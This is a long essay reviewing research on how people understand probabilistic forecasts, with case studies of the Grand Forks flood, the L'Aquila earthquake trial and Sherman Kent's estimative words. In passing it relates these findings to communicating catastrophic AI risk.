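Research in Germany's *How well do Germans understand weather risks* (2020) reports the most recent survey of the public. Only a fifth of respondents knew that a 30% chance of rain in Berlin means that it rains there on 30% of the days with that forecast. This is no better than the European results of 2002, despite 18 more years of percentages in the media, though the samples and perhaps the wording were different. Respondents also did badly on questions that don't involve probability. Only a fifth knew that a gap of 30 seconds between lightning and thunder puts the storm about 10 kilometres away, and two-thirds wrongly believed that higher temperatures mean stronger ultraviolet radiation. Misunderstanding the chance of rain is no more a reason to stop publishing probabilities than misjudging a storm's distance is a reason to stop issuing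 thunderstorm warnings.

Set side by side, the results look like wild swings in public understanding.

| Survey | Respondents | Answer counted as correct | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy and colleagues, forecast of 30% | 79 in Eugene, mostly students | 30% chance at any one point | 39% |
| Murphy and colleagues, forecast of "likely" | 78 of the same people | Likely at any one point | 28% |
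| Gigerenzer and colleagues, New York | 103 in public places | Rain on 30% of days like tomorrow | About two-thirds |
| Gigerenzer and colleagues, four European cities | 647 in public places | Rain on 30% of days like tomorrow | A fifth to a third |
| Research in Germany | German public | Rain on 30% of days with that forecast | A fifth |

Much of the difference between the surveys' results probably comes from the answers they offered. The Eugene list included "somewhere in the area", which most people chose, and the five-city list didn't. Only 3% of the Eugene group chose the "time" answer, the favourite in Europe. Gigerenzer's group thought this might be partly because the two popular answers in Eugene were longer and more carefully worded than the others. The "days" answer has another disadvantage, because someone asked about tomorrow may reasonably find it odd to be told about other days.

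Two psychologists, Marie Juanchich and Miroslav Sirota, argued in 2019 that the standard "correct" answer is simply cumbersome. When they offered people a more natural one, that 30% of simulations predict rain in the forecast area, the vast majority chose it. Mylne counts this in the public's favour, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the new answer describes roughly where the number comes from and leaves out how often rain follows. It also says "in the forecast area", so a person who chose it might still be making the most common mistake in Eugene.

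### How the objections hold up

People surveyed in Eugene understood that an 80% chance of rain meant a 20% chance of none, and in five cities most could restate 30% correctly, so the claim that people don't understand probabilities is too broad. But they often didn't know what event the percentage referred to, such as rain at their house or somewhere in the county, and forecasters rarely told them. Removing the number wouldn't fix that, and neither would adjusting it with the public's interpretation in mind, as about half of the Weather Service's forecasters were doing in 1972. Raising 60% to 80% leaves listeners just as unsure what the number refers to and also makes it wrong.

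The European results show a worse problem than confusion over places. People who think a 30% chance of rain means rain for 30% of the time, or over 30% of the region, believe that it will certainly rain at some hour or somewhere. They miss the uncertainty that the probability was meant to convey.

Whether misunderstanding a chance of rain matters depends on the decision. Gigerenzer's group also asked people at what chance of rain they would take an umbrella on an errand of about an hour. The average was 56% for those who chose the "days" answer, 54% for "time" and 51% for "region". The researchers noted that the differences were small and in the expected direction. People with the wrong meaning can behave almost correctly on such an errand because the readings imply similar chances of rain. If rain will cover 30% of the region, the chance that it covers the way to the shop is about 30%. If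 rain will fall for 30% of the day, the chance that it interrupts a particular hour is only a little higher. The readings lead to different choices for someone who will be outdoors all day, or for an official responsible for the whole region.

Only 7% of respondents to the American survey preferred a forecast with the uncertainty removed, which gives little support to the claim that users want a yes or no. Emergency managers are a harder case because they have to decide whether to act. In a study that Fundel and colleagues cite, about 30% of German emergency managers said they would begin preparing for a storm at a probability of 50%, and about 35% said 70%. At a 60% chance, the first group would prepare and the second would not, so no single yes or no could suit both. These managers may still welcome an official warning, since many work under rules that require them to act when one arrives.

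The surveys offer only indirect evidence about trust. In the research company's 60 interviews and four focus groups in 2014, all the British users assumed that forecasts were uncertain to some degree, and expected more accuracy for tomorrow than for next week. Admitting that uncertainty therefore seems unlikely to shock them. But they were looking at sample designs, and none had just had a harvest or wedding ruined by rain that was given a 20% chance.

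When the Eugene questionnaire asked why forecasters use percentages, 56 of 78 people chose the answer about describing uncertainty. Another 15 thought the amount of rain must be hard to measure, and only seven chose the cynical answer, that forecasters were hedging so their forecasts would "never be completely wrong". For a rainy day, respondents also rated forecasts as better the higher their stated probability of rain, which is how the Brier score would rank them. If they had thought a percentage could never be wrong, they would have had no reason to rate one forecast below another.

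### What people say and what they do

Questionnaires measure what people say a forecast means, usually by having them choose from prewritten answers. Morss and her colleagues doubted that this was the right thing to measure. They argued that people's ability to use the information successfully might matter more than their ability to define it as a meteorologist would.

Stated preferences can also be unreliable. Fundel and colleagues found that what one of their professional groups said it wanted did not match what it preferred in practice, and they cite other research in which people did not always prefer the display they understood best. They therefore gave German emergency managers, road crews and electricity grid operators probabilities even where these users had not asked for them or had said they preferred a single forecast. For the emergency managers, they put five displays of the same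 probabilities into an online system and recorded which ones each control centre opened during ordinary work, and when.

Gubernath and Fleischhut (2022) studied thunderstorm forecasts for areas of different sizes. A larger area raises the published probability, but people saw less risk in the forecasts for larger areas and were less likely to say they would take precautions. That is sensible if they understood that the storm might strike somewhere else. Yet how people said they interpreted the area was only a rough guide to how much risk they perceived and what they would do.

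## Experiments on how people use words and numbers for risk

Researchers can test whether people can use a probability by giving them a forecast and a decision to make, then paying them according to the result. Roulston, Bolton and colleagues (*A Laboratory Study of the Benefits of Including Uncertainty Information*, 2006) did this in the summer of 2004 with 51 students at Pennsylvania State University, who each ran an imaginary company that salted roads.

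Each game lasted 30 nights, and salting cost 1,000 tokens a night. A player who didn't salt before a freeze paid a penalty that depended on the next morning's traffic, from 2,000 tokens on a Saturday night to 10,000 on a Wednesday. Under the cost-loss rule, a player should salt on Wednesday if the chance of freezing is above 10%, but on Saturday only if it is above 50%. Everyone played three games and received a dollar for every 1,000 tokens left at the end of one randomly chosen game.

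All the players saw the same predicted temperatures and then the same weather. Seventeen knew only that forecasts were wrong by about 2°F on average. Another 19 saw a range for each night's forecast, with a two-thirds chance of containing the actual temperature. The last 15 saw the range and the probability of freezing.

Roulston and colleagues scored each choice by its expected profit under the true probabilities. Players who saw only the temperature averaged 14,180 tokens a game. Those who also saw the range averaged 15,590, and those who saw the range and the probability of freezing averaged 15,840. The extra information raised expected profit by 10–12% and cut the variance of that profit, a measure of how risky the choices were, by more than a quarter. Adding the freezing probability to the range made no detectable difference, but no group got the probability alone, so the experiment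 can't show which of the two works better.

The groups actually won almost the same amounts, 14,530, 14,530 and 14,690 tokens. Luck had cancelled out the difference, so a manager who judged the forecasts by 90 nights of results would have concluded that the extra information was useless.

The advantage was also much smaller in the third game than in the first, partly because the weather led to fewer close decisions, and information about uncertainty changes only close decisions. A player following the cost-loss rule and one who salted whenever the forecast was within 2°F of freezing would have chosen differently on six nights of the first game, but on only two or three nights of each later game.

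In *A laboratory-based study of understanding of uncertainty* (2009), a British follow-up by Mark Roulston and Todd Kaplan, students chose which of two temperature outcomes was more likely and won a little cash if the one they chose happened. According to Mylne, students who saw only a single predicted temperature picked the more probable outcome 68.5% of the time, and students who also saw ranges picked it 85.2% of the time. Nearly all of the gap came from questions that the single figure couldn't settle. In a similar experiment in 2015, students with the single figure did marginally better on the easy questions, so ranges may confuse a few people when they aren't needed.

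### Missed forecasts and false alarms

Forecasters who publish probabilities may still worry about losing trust after a bad miss. Susan Joslyn, a psychologist at the University of Washington, and her doctoral student Jared LeClerc tested this with their own version of the salting game and published the results in 2012. LeClerc (2014) describes the design in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*. In the game, 304 students made 120 decisions each. Salting cost $1,000 in game money and an unsalted freeze cost $6,000, so salting was worthwhile at any chance of freezing above about 17%. The forecasts were off by an average of 3.3°F on half the nights and 6.5°F on the other half.

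Some players saw only the predicted temperature. Others also saw the chance of freezing, either as a percentage or as a number of "days like this" out of 100. A fourth group got advice on whether to salt, which a computer worked out from the probability and the costs.

With the less accurate forecasts, the chance of freezing was never below 26%, so the right choice was to salt every night. But players became more reluctant to salt as the errors grew. *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making*, a conference abstract, reports that giving players probabilities reduced that reluctance and raised their trust in the forecast. Players given advice did no better than players given only the temperature, and adding advice to the probability did not improve decisions further.

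The payment rule may have encouraged gambling, because participants earned real money only if they finished with more than $24,000 in game money, the amount left after salting every night. But the rule was the same for all the groups, so it doesn't explain why probabilities helped.

LeClerc and Joslyn next studied false alarms, in an experiment published in 2015. The usual worry is that people stop obeying warnings after too many false alarms, which is known as the cry-wolf effect. Remedies include warning less often and giving the probability along with the warning.

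The researchers recruited 388 students for 60 nights each and analysed data from 354 of them. Failing to salt before a freeze now cost $5,000, so the correct threshold for salting was 20%. Everyone except a control group received advice from a computer, and the researchers varied how high the chance of freezing had to be before it advised salting. Half of the advised players also saw the probability of freezing. The last two columns of the table show the average expected cost of a night's decision, so lower is better.

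| Computer advised salting from | False alarms, as share of advice to salt | Freezes without advice to salt (of 18) | Cost with advice only | Cost with advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 0 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 64% | 2 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 60% | 6 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 53% | 11 | $1,042 | $997 |

Adding the probability saved about $50 a night on average, roughly three-quarters of a standard deviation (a measure of how much players differed from one another). It had a smaller effect on trust, which rose from 2.5 to 2.7 on a six-point scale. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% to reduce false alarms did not significantly change decisions, trust or obedience.

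PreventionWeb, a United Nations site on disaster risk, announced the study as the first evidence that false alarms contribute to people ignoring weather warnings. The thesis supports a milder claim. Trust rose a little as false alarms fell, but players followed the advice least closely when it came too readily or too rarely. The test was also limited because the computers had fairly similar false alarm rates. Even the computer that warned least often was wrong in 53% of its warnings, and getting down to that rate from 64% meant missing nine more freezes.

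A player who salted every night without reading a forecast would have had an expected cost of $1,000. LeClerc excluded players who did this from the analysis, on the grounds that they were probably just securing the minimum prize. Players given only the temperature averaged $1,084, and the best group in the table averaged $991. Following the 20% rule would have brought the cost down to $920. So probabilities made people better at the task, but they still fell well short of doing it well.

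British severe weather warnings give advice as a colour that combines the likelihood of bad weather with its impact. Mylne describes an experiment in which Mu and colleagues (2018) gave some people the colour alone and others the colour with the separate levels of likelihood and impact. People who also saw the levels made better decisions, though the colour influenced them more than the levels did.

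### Ice cream and 8,220 players

The Met Office used an online game to test whether these findings applied to people who aren't students. *The Met Office Weather Game* (Stephens, Spiegelhalter and colleagues, 2019) analyses the results. Players helped an ice-cream seller choose where and when to work. In the rain questions, they saw one of nine displays of the same forecast, picked the three shifts they thought least likely to be wet, and said how sure they were. The game graded their answers with an adjusted Brier score, and 8,220 people finished it.

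Players who saw a percentage chose best. Among those whose highest qualification was GCSE level (exams taken at about 16), 69% answered all four rain questions correctly when they had the percentage alone, compared with 86% of graduates. Stephens and colleagues found that 15% of GCSE-level players answered all four correctly when they had only a weather symbol.

Some of the gain was inevitable, because two of the four questions were designed so that players needed a number to tell the shifts apart. The results for players who saw a rating of "low" (0–20%), "medium" (30–60%) or "high" (70–100%) are more informative. On one of those two questions, they did about as badly as players who saw only the symbol. They also overestimated the chance of rain when it was 0% and rated "low". Players could answer the first question with any of the displays, and their answers showed no sign that percentages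 confused anybody.

The game had weaknesses. Players were volunteers, they could win only a small prize, and about 15% seem to have given the chance of no rain when asked for the chance of rain.

### What "likely" means to a reader

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science for governments, has long used words with fixed numerical meanings. In its reports, "likely" means a chance of 66–100%, "very likely" means 90–100% and "unlikely" means 0–33%. The panel lists these meanings in a table for readers.

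David Budescu, a psychologist, and his colleagues tested whether readers take in those meanings, in studies published in 2009, 2012 and 2014. They asked people what probability the panel's terms conveyed in sentences from its reports. Readers gave answers closer to 50% than the panel intended, taking "very likely" to mean a lower probability and "very unlikely" a higher one. A table elsewhere in the report did little to correct them. The 2014 study found the same pattern in samples from 25 countries. Such a wide range is rare, as most experiments on climate uncertainty have used people in Europe and the United States, according to *Communications about uncertainty in scientific climate-related findings* (Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2021).

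Putting the numbers inside the sentence, as in "very likely (90–100%)", brought readers' estimates closer to the intended range and to one another. The two improvements are probably connected. The range for "very unlikely" (0–10%) starts at zero, so nearly every mistake in reading it raises the average estimate. Reducing the scatter therefore also reduces the pull towards the middle.

Medicine has the same problem with words. *Communicating Uncertain Climate Futures* (Craig, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) summarised 17 earlier reviews of risk communication, 12 of them about health. In one case, experts had used "common" to mean 58.7%, and laypeople's estimates of its meaning ranged from 10% to 100%.

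People also read the same term as more probable when the event is worse, so a "slight chance" of a hurricane sounds likelier than a "slight chance" of a shower. Similarly, in the Weather Game, many players who weren't shown a percentage thought that heavy showers with a 70% chance were more likely than drizzle with a 90% chance. People also tend to interpret probabilities on political subjects like climate change or gun control in line with what they already believe, and they can do this more easily with words than with numbers. Numbers don't fully prevent this, though, since one study found that more numerate people were more prone to it.

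### Which findings have been repeated

Ripberger, Bell and colleagues (2020) gathered 327 studies from weather, health and other fields for *Research Guided Recommendations for Communicating Uncertainty and Probabilities*, a "living" review to which they planned to keep adding new studies. They scored each study from 1 to 3 on each of three questions: whether its results would apply to the wider population, whether it could show cause and effect, and how close its subject was to weather hazards. They cite many more studies for some findings than for others.

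| Finding | Studies cited |
|---|---|
| People decide better, understand more or trust more with a probability than with a single-value forecast | 15 |
| Communicators should put a number next to a verbal term | 7 |
| Percentages and frequencies such as "3 in 10" work about equally well overall | 7 |
| People read a verbal term as more likely when the event is severe | 4 |
| People think an event is more likely near the end of the forecast period | 2 |
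| A "moderate" risk causes more worry if it was previously "low" than if it was previously "high" | 2 |
| Percentages for rare events are especially easy to misread | 1 |

The first finding has the most support, and Ripberger and colleagues rate the studies on that topic highly. However, Joslyn is an author of at least eight of the 15 studies, and three more came from Roulston or the British collaboration he started. Many of those experiments use similar games with similar students, so they are not very independent tests of the finding.

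Ripberger's group rated the many studies of verbal terms low in quality, especially those on severity. Studies of numerical formats were better at showing cause and effect but seldom used representative samples. The published version of the review, *Communicating Probability Information in Weather Forecasts*, concludes that ordinary people can use probabilities if communicators present them with care, and that doing so usually improves decisions.

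Health research has produced similar findings about words. Four of the reviews that Craig and colleagues summarise found that verbal descriptions of risk worked less well than numbers, though one on heart disease found that they helped, and the overall advice is to use both. The evidence on pictures is less clear. Ripberger's group advises against bar charts because they can increase misunderstanding, while Craig's group counts them among the formats that help. The two groups' conclusions aren't independent, as Ripberger's review is one of the 17 that Craig's group summarises.

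Patients often understand a frequency such as "4 in 10 people" better than a percentage, but an American study in 2009 found the opposite for weather forecasts. The researchers suggested this might be because Americans were used to rain percentages, or because a rainy day has no obvious group of people to count. Stephens and colleagues cite this result and a survey of 90 British students in which 90% liked percentages and 33% liked frequencies.

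Anthropic's rating went up from "very low" to "low" in August 2026. Based on the finding about worry, readers who know the earlier rating will probably find "low" more alarming than readers who don't, although both have been told the same thing about the present risk. This is no more than a reasonable guess, because only two studies support the finding.

### Small probabilities

Most of this evidence concerns probabilities of a size that people encounter every week. The smallest chance of freezing in the false-alarm experiment was 8%, and the smallest nonzero chance of rain in the Weather Game was 10%. Statements about catastrophic AI risk concern much smaller probabilities, and the experiments on those are fewer and less reassuring.

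LeClerc reports that in an earlier salting experiment by Joslyn and Limor Nadav-Greenberg, probabilities improved decisions overall but didn't help on nights when the chance of freezing was low and salting was still the right choice. On those nights, players had the correct number and didn't act on it. This is one reason for concern, because an official considering a cheap precaution against an unlikely but enormous loss is in the same position.

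Psychologists have found that people usually give too much weight to a small chance when somebody describes it to them, but too little when they learn about it through experience, because most of the time nothing happens. A flood manager who has seen 20 quiet years may therefore discount a 1% annual chance that would alarm a newcomer reading it in a report.

The format of a small risk changes how large it seems. In one study that Ripberger's group describes, pregnant women thought a risk was greater when they saw it as "1 in X" (such as 1 in 200) than as an equal fraction with a larger top number (such as 5 in 1,000), though they understood both forms equally well. In a study of lotteries, "1 in X" also made a chance seem larger, and people found it the easiest form to interpret.

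"1 in X" is a poor way to compare risks, however. Craig's group reports that people often focus too much on the top number and too little on the bottom one. The top numbers in "1 in 1,000" and "1 in 10,000" are identical, so the tenfold difference is easy to overlook. It is much clearer when the same risks are written as "10 in 10,000" and "1 in 10,000". Small percentages are also easy to confuse, since 0.1% and 0.01% differ by only one zero. The study in the last row of the table found that people were particularly likely to misinterpret percentages for rare events.

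The familiar term "100-year flood" can mislead people. Engineers use it for a flood with a 1% chance of happening in any year, but it sounds as if such floods come on a schedule. People misjudge the chance of another one, especially after a recent flood.

Charts that place an unfamiliar risk among known ones help people understand very small risks, and readers who are weak with numbers struggle with charts that lack these comparisons. Joslyn and LeClerc also tried telling people how much higher than usual the odds of a rare, destructive event were, which made them more willing to take precautions whenever the odds were elevated. But a multiple alone doesn't show how large the risk is, because a rise from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 and a rise from 1% to 10% are both "ten times the usual chance".

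Readers can also take low-probability words to mean something less likely than the writer intended. Karl Halvor Teigen, a Norwegian psychologist, and his colleagues found that people often use "improbable" for things that have never happened, with a chance of around 1%, when an expert might mean 10–20%. Budescu's readers erred in the other direction, towards 50%, but his study asked people what probability a term conveyed, while Teigen's looked at which outcomes people thought it described. A writer who uses only the word can't know which mistake a reader will make. Other psychologists have suggested putting the number before the word where underestimating a risk would be disastrous.

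Evaluators of rare risks will often want to give a range. Kause and colleagues found that readers of climate findings understand ranges better when they see both ends, so "between 0.1% and 1%" should be clearer than "below 1%". Explaining why the figure is uncertain also helped, but a general disclaimer that nobody can ever be sure can reduce trust in a forecast.

The psychologist Erik Løhre and his colleagues found in two papers that people often take a vaguer or wider estimate as a sign that an event is more likely and its consequences more severe. Evaluators who widen a range to be honest about what they don't know may therefore sound more worried than those who give a single figure.

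That reaction may be sensible when the range is very wide, because the cost-loss rule depends on the average of the plausible values, and the highest ones pull that average up. Løhre's readers were presumably following an impression rather than working out an average, so their reaction won't always match the rule.

### Do students stand in for officials?

The surveys described earlier found that many people couldn't say what a 30% chance of rain referred to, while people in the experiments used probabilities with some success. What the players were told explains much of this difference. In the salting games, the event was a temperature below freezing in one town on one night, so players didn't have to guess whether the number described an area or a length of time. They also saw the result.

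The choice of participants is a harder problem. Of the 89 studies that Kause's group reviewed, 65 used students or people recruited online, seven had nationally representative samples, and only six used policymakers or scientists. The results for students come mainly from young people who are good with numbers and are spending tokens that aren't their own.

Experts seem to have this difficulty too. One of the reviews Craig's group covers found that doctors commonly overestimated some of the probabilities involved in diagnostic tests. In a British study of people working in climate-related organisations, 79% said probability estimates made maps harder to understand, and 46% said the same about graphs.

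The closest thing to a test on specialists in Mylne's account is a game that Ramos and colleagues (2013) ran during a session at a European geosciences conference. Participants decided whether to open a gate that would flood farmland to save a city. They played once with the uncertainty range and the probability of a flood, and once with mostly just a best estimate of the river's level. They earned more when they had the uncertainty information. Without it, they were too cautious and paid for unnecessary flooding of farmland, whereas the students became reluctant to salt when forecasts were poor. Probabilities helped in both cases, which makes it less likely that only students benefit from them. The conference game was small, though, and its players had chosen to attend a session on the subject.

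Officials also face conditions that none of these games reproduced. They have to justify wasted precautions to others, and they make many decisions only once, without 30 nights of results to learn from. In the salting games and the Weather Game, the researchers made outcomes match the stated probabilities, so a 30% chance really was 30%. Players had no good reason to doubt a number and only had to decide what to do with it. An official reading an estimate of catastrophic AI risk also has to decide how far to trust it.

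## How officials have acted on uncertain forecasts

In late February 1997 the US National Weather Service published two figures for the coming spring flood at Grand Forks, North Dakota, and East Grand Forks, Minnesota, on opposite banks of the Red River. The river would crest at 47.5 feet if no more rain or snow fell, and at 49 feet, just above the 1979 record of 48.8 feet, if the usual amount fell. City officials added three feet to the higher figure and prepared for 52 feet. On 18 April the levees gave way at river heights between 51.6 and 53 feet, and the river later crested at 54.35 feet. Water covered nearly 90% of the area, and a fire destroyed 11 downtown buildings. Nobody there died, but the National Research Council's *Communicating Uncertainties in Weather and Climate Information* (2003), a workshop summary, puts the losses in and around the two towns at $3.6 billion.

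### The missing margin at Grand Forks

The Weather Service gave no probability or margin of error with either figure, although it could have calculated both from its own records. The river at East Grand Forks reached or passed the higher figure in six of the 12 outlooks issued from 1980 through 1997. There was therefore about an even chance of a crest above 49 feet.

Few of its users read it that way. The policy researcher Roger Pielke interviewed decision makers in the river basin a month after the flood, and the online textbook Oceanography in the 21st Century's *El Niño Policy Issues* quotes his findings. Some had taken the two figures as the lowest and highest possible crests. Others took 49 feet as a maximum, which is how the local newspaper reported it on 8 April, or as an exact prediction. Those who allowed for some error gave estimates of it ranging from one foot to six.

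Forecasters meant their 49-foot forecast to alarm people, because a flood that high would be a record. But many residents found it reassuring, according to the National Weather Service's *Service Delivery*, part of an official review completed in 1998. The forecast was only 0.2 feet above a flood the city had survived, and the service's 1979 forecast, also 49 feet, had been almost exactly right.

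Repeating the number made it seem firmer. According to the National Weather Service's timetable of the flood, the service quoted 49 feet in two more outlooks in March and then every day from 3 to 13 April. On 3 April its river model predicted a crest well below that, but the forecasters were reluctant to lower the figure. Then a blizzard on 5 and 6 April brought one to three inches of precipitation. Until then the service had described 49 feet as the crest "with normal" precipitation. Because more than the normal amount had now fallen, it dropped that condition but kept the number. Residents who expected the blizzard to raise the forecast could easily conclude that the storm had made no difference.

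The forecast for Grand Forks rose from 50 feet on 14 April to 52 on the evening of the 17th, 53 the next morning and 54 that night. Each increase encouraged crews to add "just one more foot" to the levees, until it was too late to move people and materials to defend critical buildings and higher neighbourhoods. Grand Forks tried to save everything, whereas Fargo, upstream, had given up certain streets to protect the rest of the city.

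The forecast went wrong mainly in converting the river's flow into a height. Forecasters do this with a rating curve based on past measurements. Nobody had measured the river above its 1979 record, so the service's software extrapolated the curve. The Army Corps of Engineers had a more accurate curve, but the service was not using it. The National Weather Service's *Forecasting Methodology* adds that without the blizzard, crests along the river would generally have stayed within the outlooks.

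Even so, an error of 5.35 feet was ordinary, since past flood predictions there had been off by about 10%. If possible crests followed a bell curve centred on 49 feet with a standard deviation of 4.9 feet, the chance of a crest above 52 feet was about 27%, and the chance of one at least as high as the actual crest was about 14%. Under the cost-loss rule, a 27% chance of losing $3.6 billion would have justified spending nearly $1 billion on a precaution that prevented the whole loss. No such precaution existed, but officials who knew these odds would have had a strong case for deciding early which neighbourhoods to give up.

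One vague statement worked well. At a national press conference on 18 March, a Weather Service representative warned of "more water than you've ever seen before", and sales of federal flood insurance rose sharply. A householder buying insurance needs to know only that a very bad flood is likely enough to justify the premium, but an engineer choosing the height of a levee needs to know the chance of a crest above each possible height. Neither the warning nor the figure of 49 feet gave those chances.

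Investigators disagreed about the main lesson. Pielke wanted the service to understand and communicate its uncertainty better, but he also wanted towns to rely less on forecasts, and thought the service should not be deciding how much risk a community takes. According to the workshop summary, Grand Forks officials had in effect handed that decision to the forecasters by asking for a single number. Todhunter (2011), in *Caveant admonitus ("Let the forewarned beware")*, blames "probability-thinking" by both forecasters and officials, meaning planning for the most likely outcome, and recommends working through the worst case in advance. A full set of probabilities would have included the worst case and its probability, so his criticism applies to the 49-foot figure but hardly to a probabilistic forecast.

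### River forecasts since 1997

Ensemble river forecasts could have supplied those probabilities. The Weather Service was testing them in Iowa's Des Moines basin in the spring of 1997, but the older model it used for the Red River was incompatible with them. The National Weather Service (1998) recommended extending the Iowa system to the whole country.

Forecast users had given the review team conflicting requests. Some wanted one best estimate. Others wanted a range, though a few of them said they would use only the top of it. Some would accept a range only if it was narrow, such as two feet, but the river's record couldn't justify one that narrow. Others wanted the chance of the river exceeding each of several heights. The team was also divided, and recommended few immediate changes to what the service published.

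Residents criticized the forecast more bluntly. *Lessons from the flood* (MPR News, 2007) reports that one spray-painted "49 feet my A--" on a ruined house and that this still hurt forecasters ten years later.

In March 2009 the service's spring outlook for Fargo gave a 50% chance that the river would reach 38.6 feet, which would have been its third-highest flood on record. MPR News' *Forecasters project major Red River flooding* (2009) reported that the outlook surprised the city administrator. The 49 feet forecast in 1997 had also been a crest with an even chance of being exceeded, but this time the service stated the probability, so nobody could reasonably take the figure for a maximum.

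The shift to probabilities reached seasonal outlooks sooner than daily forecasts. *Uncertainty in River Forecasts and Implications for Emergency Management* (Hoss, 2013) reported that emergency managers were still getting a single expected water level for each of the next four days. Past forecasts had been wrong by as much as several feet and tended to be too low, increasingly so for days further ahead. Managers who knew about this bias could correct for it, but the forecast gave no information about it. Managers with their own thresholds for action, like the German ones described earlier, would have had no probability to compare with those thresholds.

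### Reassurance at L'Aquila

Officials in Italy had a much smaller probability to explain. In early 2009, after months of small tremors in the city of L'Aquila, a local laboratory technician named Gioacchino Giuliani began predicting earthquakes from measurements of radon gas. Seismologists do not accept radon as a reliable guide, and at least two of his predictions were false alarms, but they frightened people. Guido Bertolaso, the head of the Civil Protection Department, called a meeting of its scientific advisers, the Major Risks Commission, in the city on 31 March.

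In a wiretapped call before the meeting, Bertolaso told a local official that it was "more of a media operation" intended "to reassure the public". The commission concluded that a series of small tremors was not a sure sign of a large one. Bertolaso's deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, who was not a seismologist, told the press that scientists saw no danger because the tremors were releasing energy. Jordan (2013), in *Lessons of L'Aquila for Operational Earthquake Forecasting*, calls the commission's conclusion correct but incomplete, and the deputy's statement incorrect.

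Accounts differ on whether De Bernardinis gave his reassurance before or after the meeting. Jordan and Live Science's *L'Aquila Earthquake Scientists Win Manslaughter Appeal* place it before. Demichelis and Ongaro (2024), in *Public understanding and scientific uncertainty*, say he announced the meeting's outcome on television afterwards and told viewers to go home and have a glass of wine. If he spoke before the meeting, he can't have been passing on what the experts decided that day.

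Late on 5 April a magnitude-3.9 tremor shook the city. Families there traditionally spent the night outdoors after a strong shock. Vincenzo Vittorini discussed doing so with his wife and nine-year-old daughter. He remembered the official statements that each tremor made a large one less likely, and persuaded them to stay inside. At 3:32 a.m. a magnitude-6.3 earthquake brought down their building, killing his wife, his daughter and five others. More than 300 people died in and around the city.

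Thomas Jordan, a seismologist who chaired the international commission that the Italian government set up afterwards, estimates that the tremors had raised the chance of a large earthquake perhaps a hundredfold. Even after such increases, the chance is typically below 1% a day, so an alarm would almost certainly have been false. Jordan says officials were "snookered" into answering whether a larger earthquake was coming, and their answer sounded like a categorical forecast that none was coming.

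A probability would have allowed different answers for different decisions. A chance well below 1% a day could hardly justify emptying the city for weeks, but it might justify one cold night outdoors for a family in a fragile building, because a night's discomfort is small compared with the possible loss. Many residents did sleep in their cars after the tremor, but the reassurance discouraged others from doing the same.

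Whether people would have acted on the number is less certain. Demichelis and Ongaro argue that formats such as "3 in 1,000" are usually the clearest but may work badly for rare disasters. Below some point, people stop overweighting a small probability and ignore it. A clear statement that the chance was still under 1% might also have sent the Vittorini family to bed. On this view, "a hundred times the usual risk" could protect more people because it hides how small the usual risk is. Officials could have published both figures, with advice about fragile buildings, rather than choose between one that frightens people and one that they ignore.

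### Who was liable

An Italian court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientific experts of manslaughter on 22 October 2012 and sentenced each to six years in prison. Scientific societies had protested since the indictments that nobody can predict earthquakes, but the prosecution argued that the seven had assessed the risk superficially and given the public incomplete and contradictory information. In *The L’Aquila earthquake case is not “science on trial”*, Etienne and Palermo (2012) described the case as a challenge to the way officials communicate. They argued that officials in countries such as Italy had sometimes played down a danger to calm people, with few consequences for themselves if they turned out to be wrong. Physics World reported that the trial judge thought the defendants' guilt was greater because of their "conscious and uncritical" part in Bertolaso's media operation.

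The appeal court cleared the six experts in November 2014 and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. A year later the Supreme Court confirmed both results. The courts found that there had been no crime in the experts' case, according to *Verdict of the Supreme Court*, published by Italy's national geophysics institute (INGV).

Advisers can take some comfort from the L'Aquila rulings, because the courts did not hold the experts criminally liable for what followed, even though their conclusion left out the increase in risk. The courts upheld only the conviction of the official whose public statements had played down the danger. But nobody in L'Aquila had published a probability, so no court had to decide whether "below 1% a day" would have been an adequate warning. The rulings also applied Italian criminal law, and advisers elsewhere face different rules.

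The acquittals came more than five years after the indictments of June 2010, and Live Science reported fears of a "chilling effect" on scientists. An adviser who expects to be prosecuted only for missed disasters has good reason to overstate every risk or say nothing. Jordan saw no merit in prosecuting public servants who had acted in good faith, though his commission worked for the same department as the accused.

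His commission recommended separating the scientists who estimate the risk from the officials who weigh precautions against false alarms, and having the scientists give probabilities. The scientists should publish these regularly, in quiet periods as well as crises, so that people learn what ordinary figures look like. Officials should decide in advance what probability triggers each alert. Agencies shouldn't introduce a new kind of information in the middle of a crisis, as L'Aquila's officials would have had to do if they had given probabilities. At the time, none of the six countries the commission studied had standard procedures for such forecasts.

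### "Serious possibility"

Separating the roles works only if the official understands what the adviser means. Sherman Kent learned in 1951 that even people who worked together could misunderstand each other's forecasts. He sat on the board that reviewed the National Intelligence Estimates, the American intelligence agencies' joint assessments for senior officials. That March an estimate called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Kent what odds the phrase stood for. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that his answer, about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, startled the chairman, whose staff had assumed much lower odds.

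Kent then asked his fellow board members, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20-80 to 80-20. They had approved the same sentence while disagreeing about whether an attack was likely, and had not noticed because the phrase was vague.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a chart that first gave odds to 11 phrases. They decided this was finer than the evidence or the language could support. The second version had five levels between certainty and impossibility: "almost certain" (93%, give or take 6), "probable" (75%, give or take 12), "chances about even" (50%, give or take 10), "probably not" (30%, give or take 10) and "almost certainly not" (7%, give or take 5). Kent did not keep strictly to the chart. Elsewhere in the article he lists "unlikely" as a synonym of "probably not", but tells readers that it means about one chance in four.

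He also reserved the word "possible" for important events whose odds analysts couldn't estimate at all, and banned adjectives in front of it. Readers who saw the word alone would know that the odds were unknown and that some contingency planning might be wise. "Serious possibility" broke this rule because the adjective made unknown odds sound high.

The agencies never adopted the chart as a standard. Kent called his opponents "poets", and one of them replied that he was giving language a "bogus precision". He also accepted their point that many readers were poets too and would miss the exact meaning however carefully he wrote. After Foster left, Kent gave up on an agreed vocabulary and settled for winning over colleagues one at a time.

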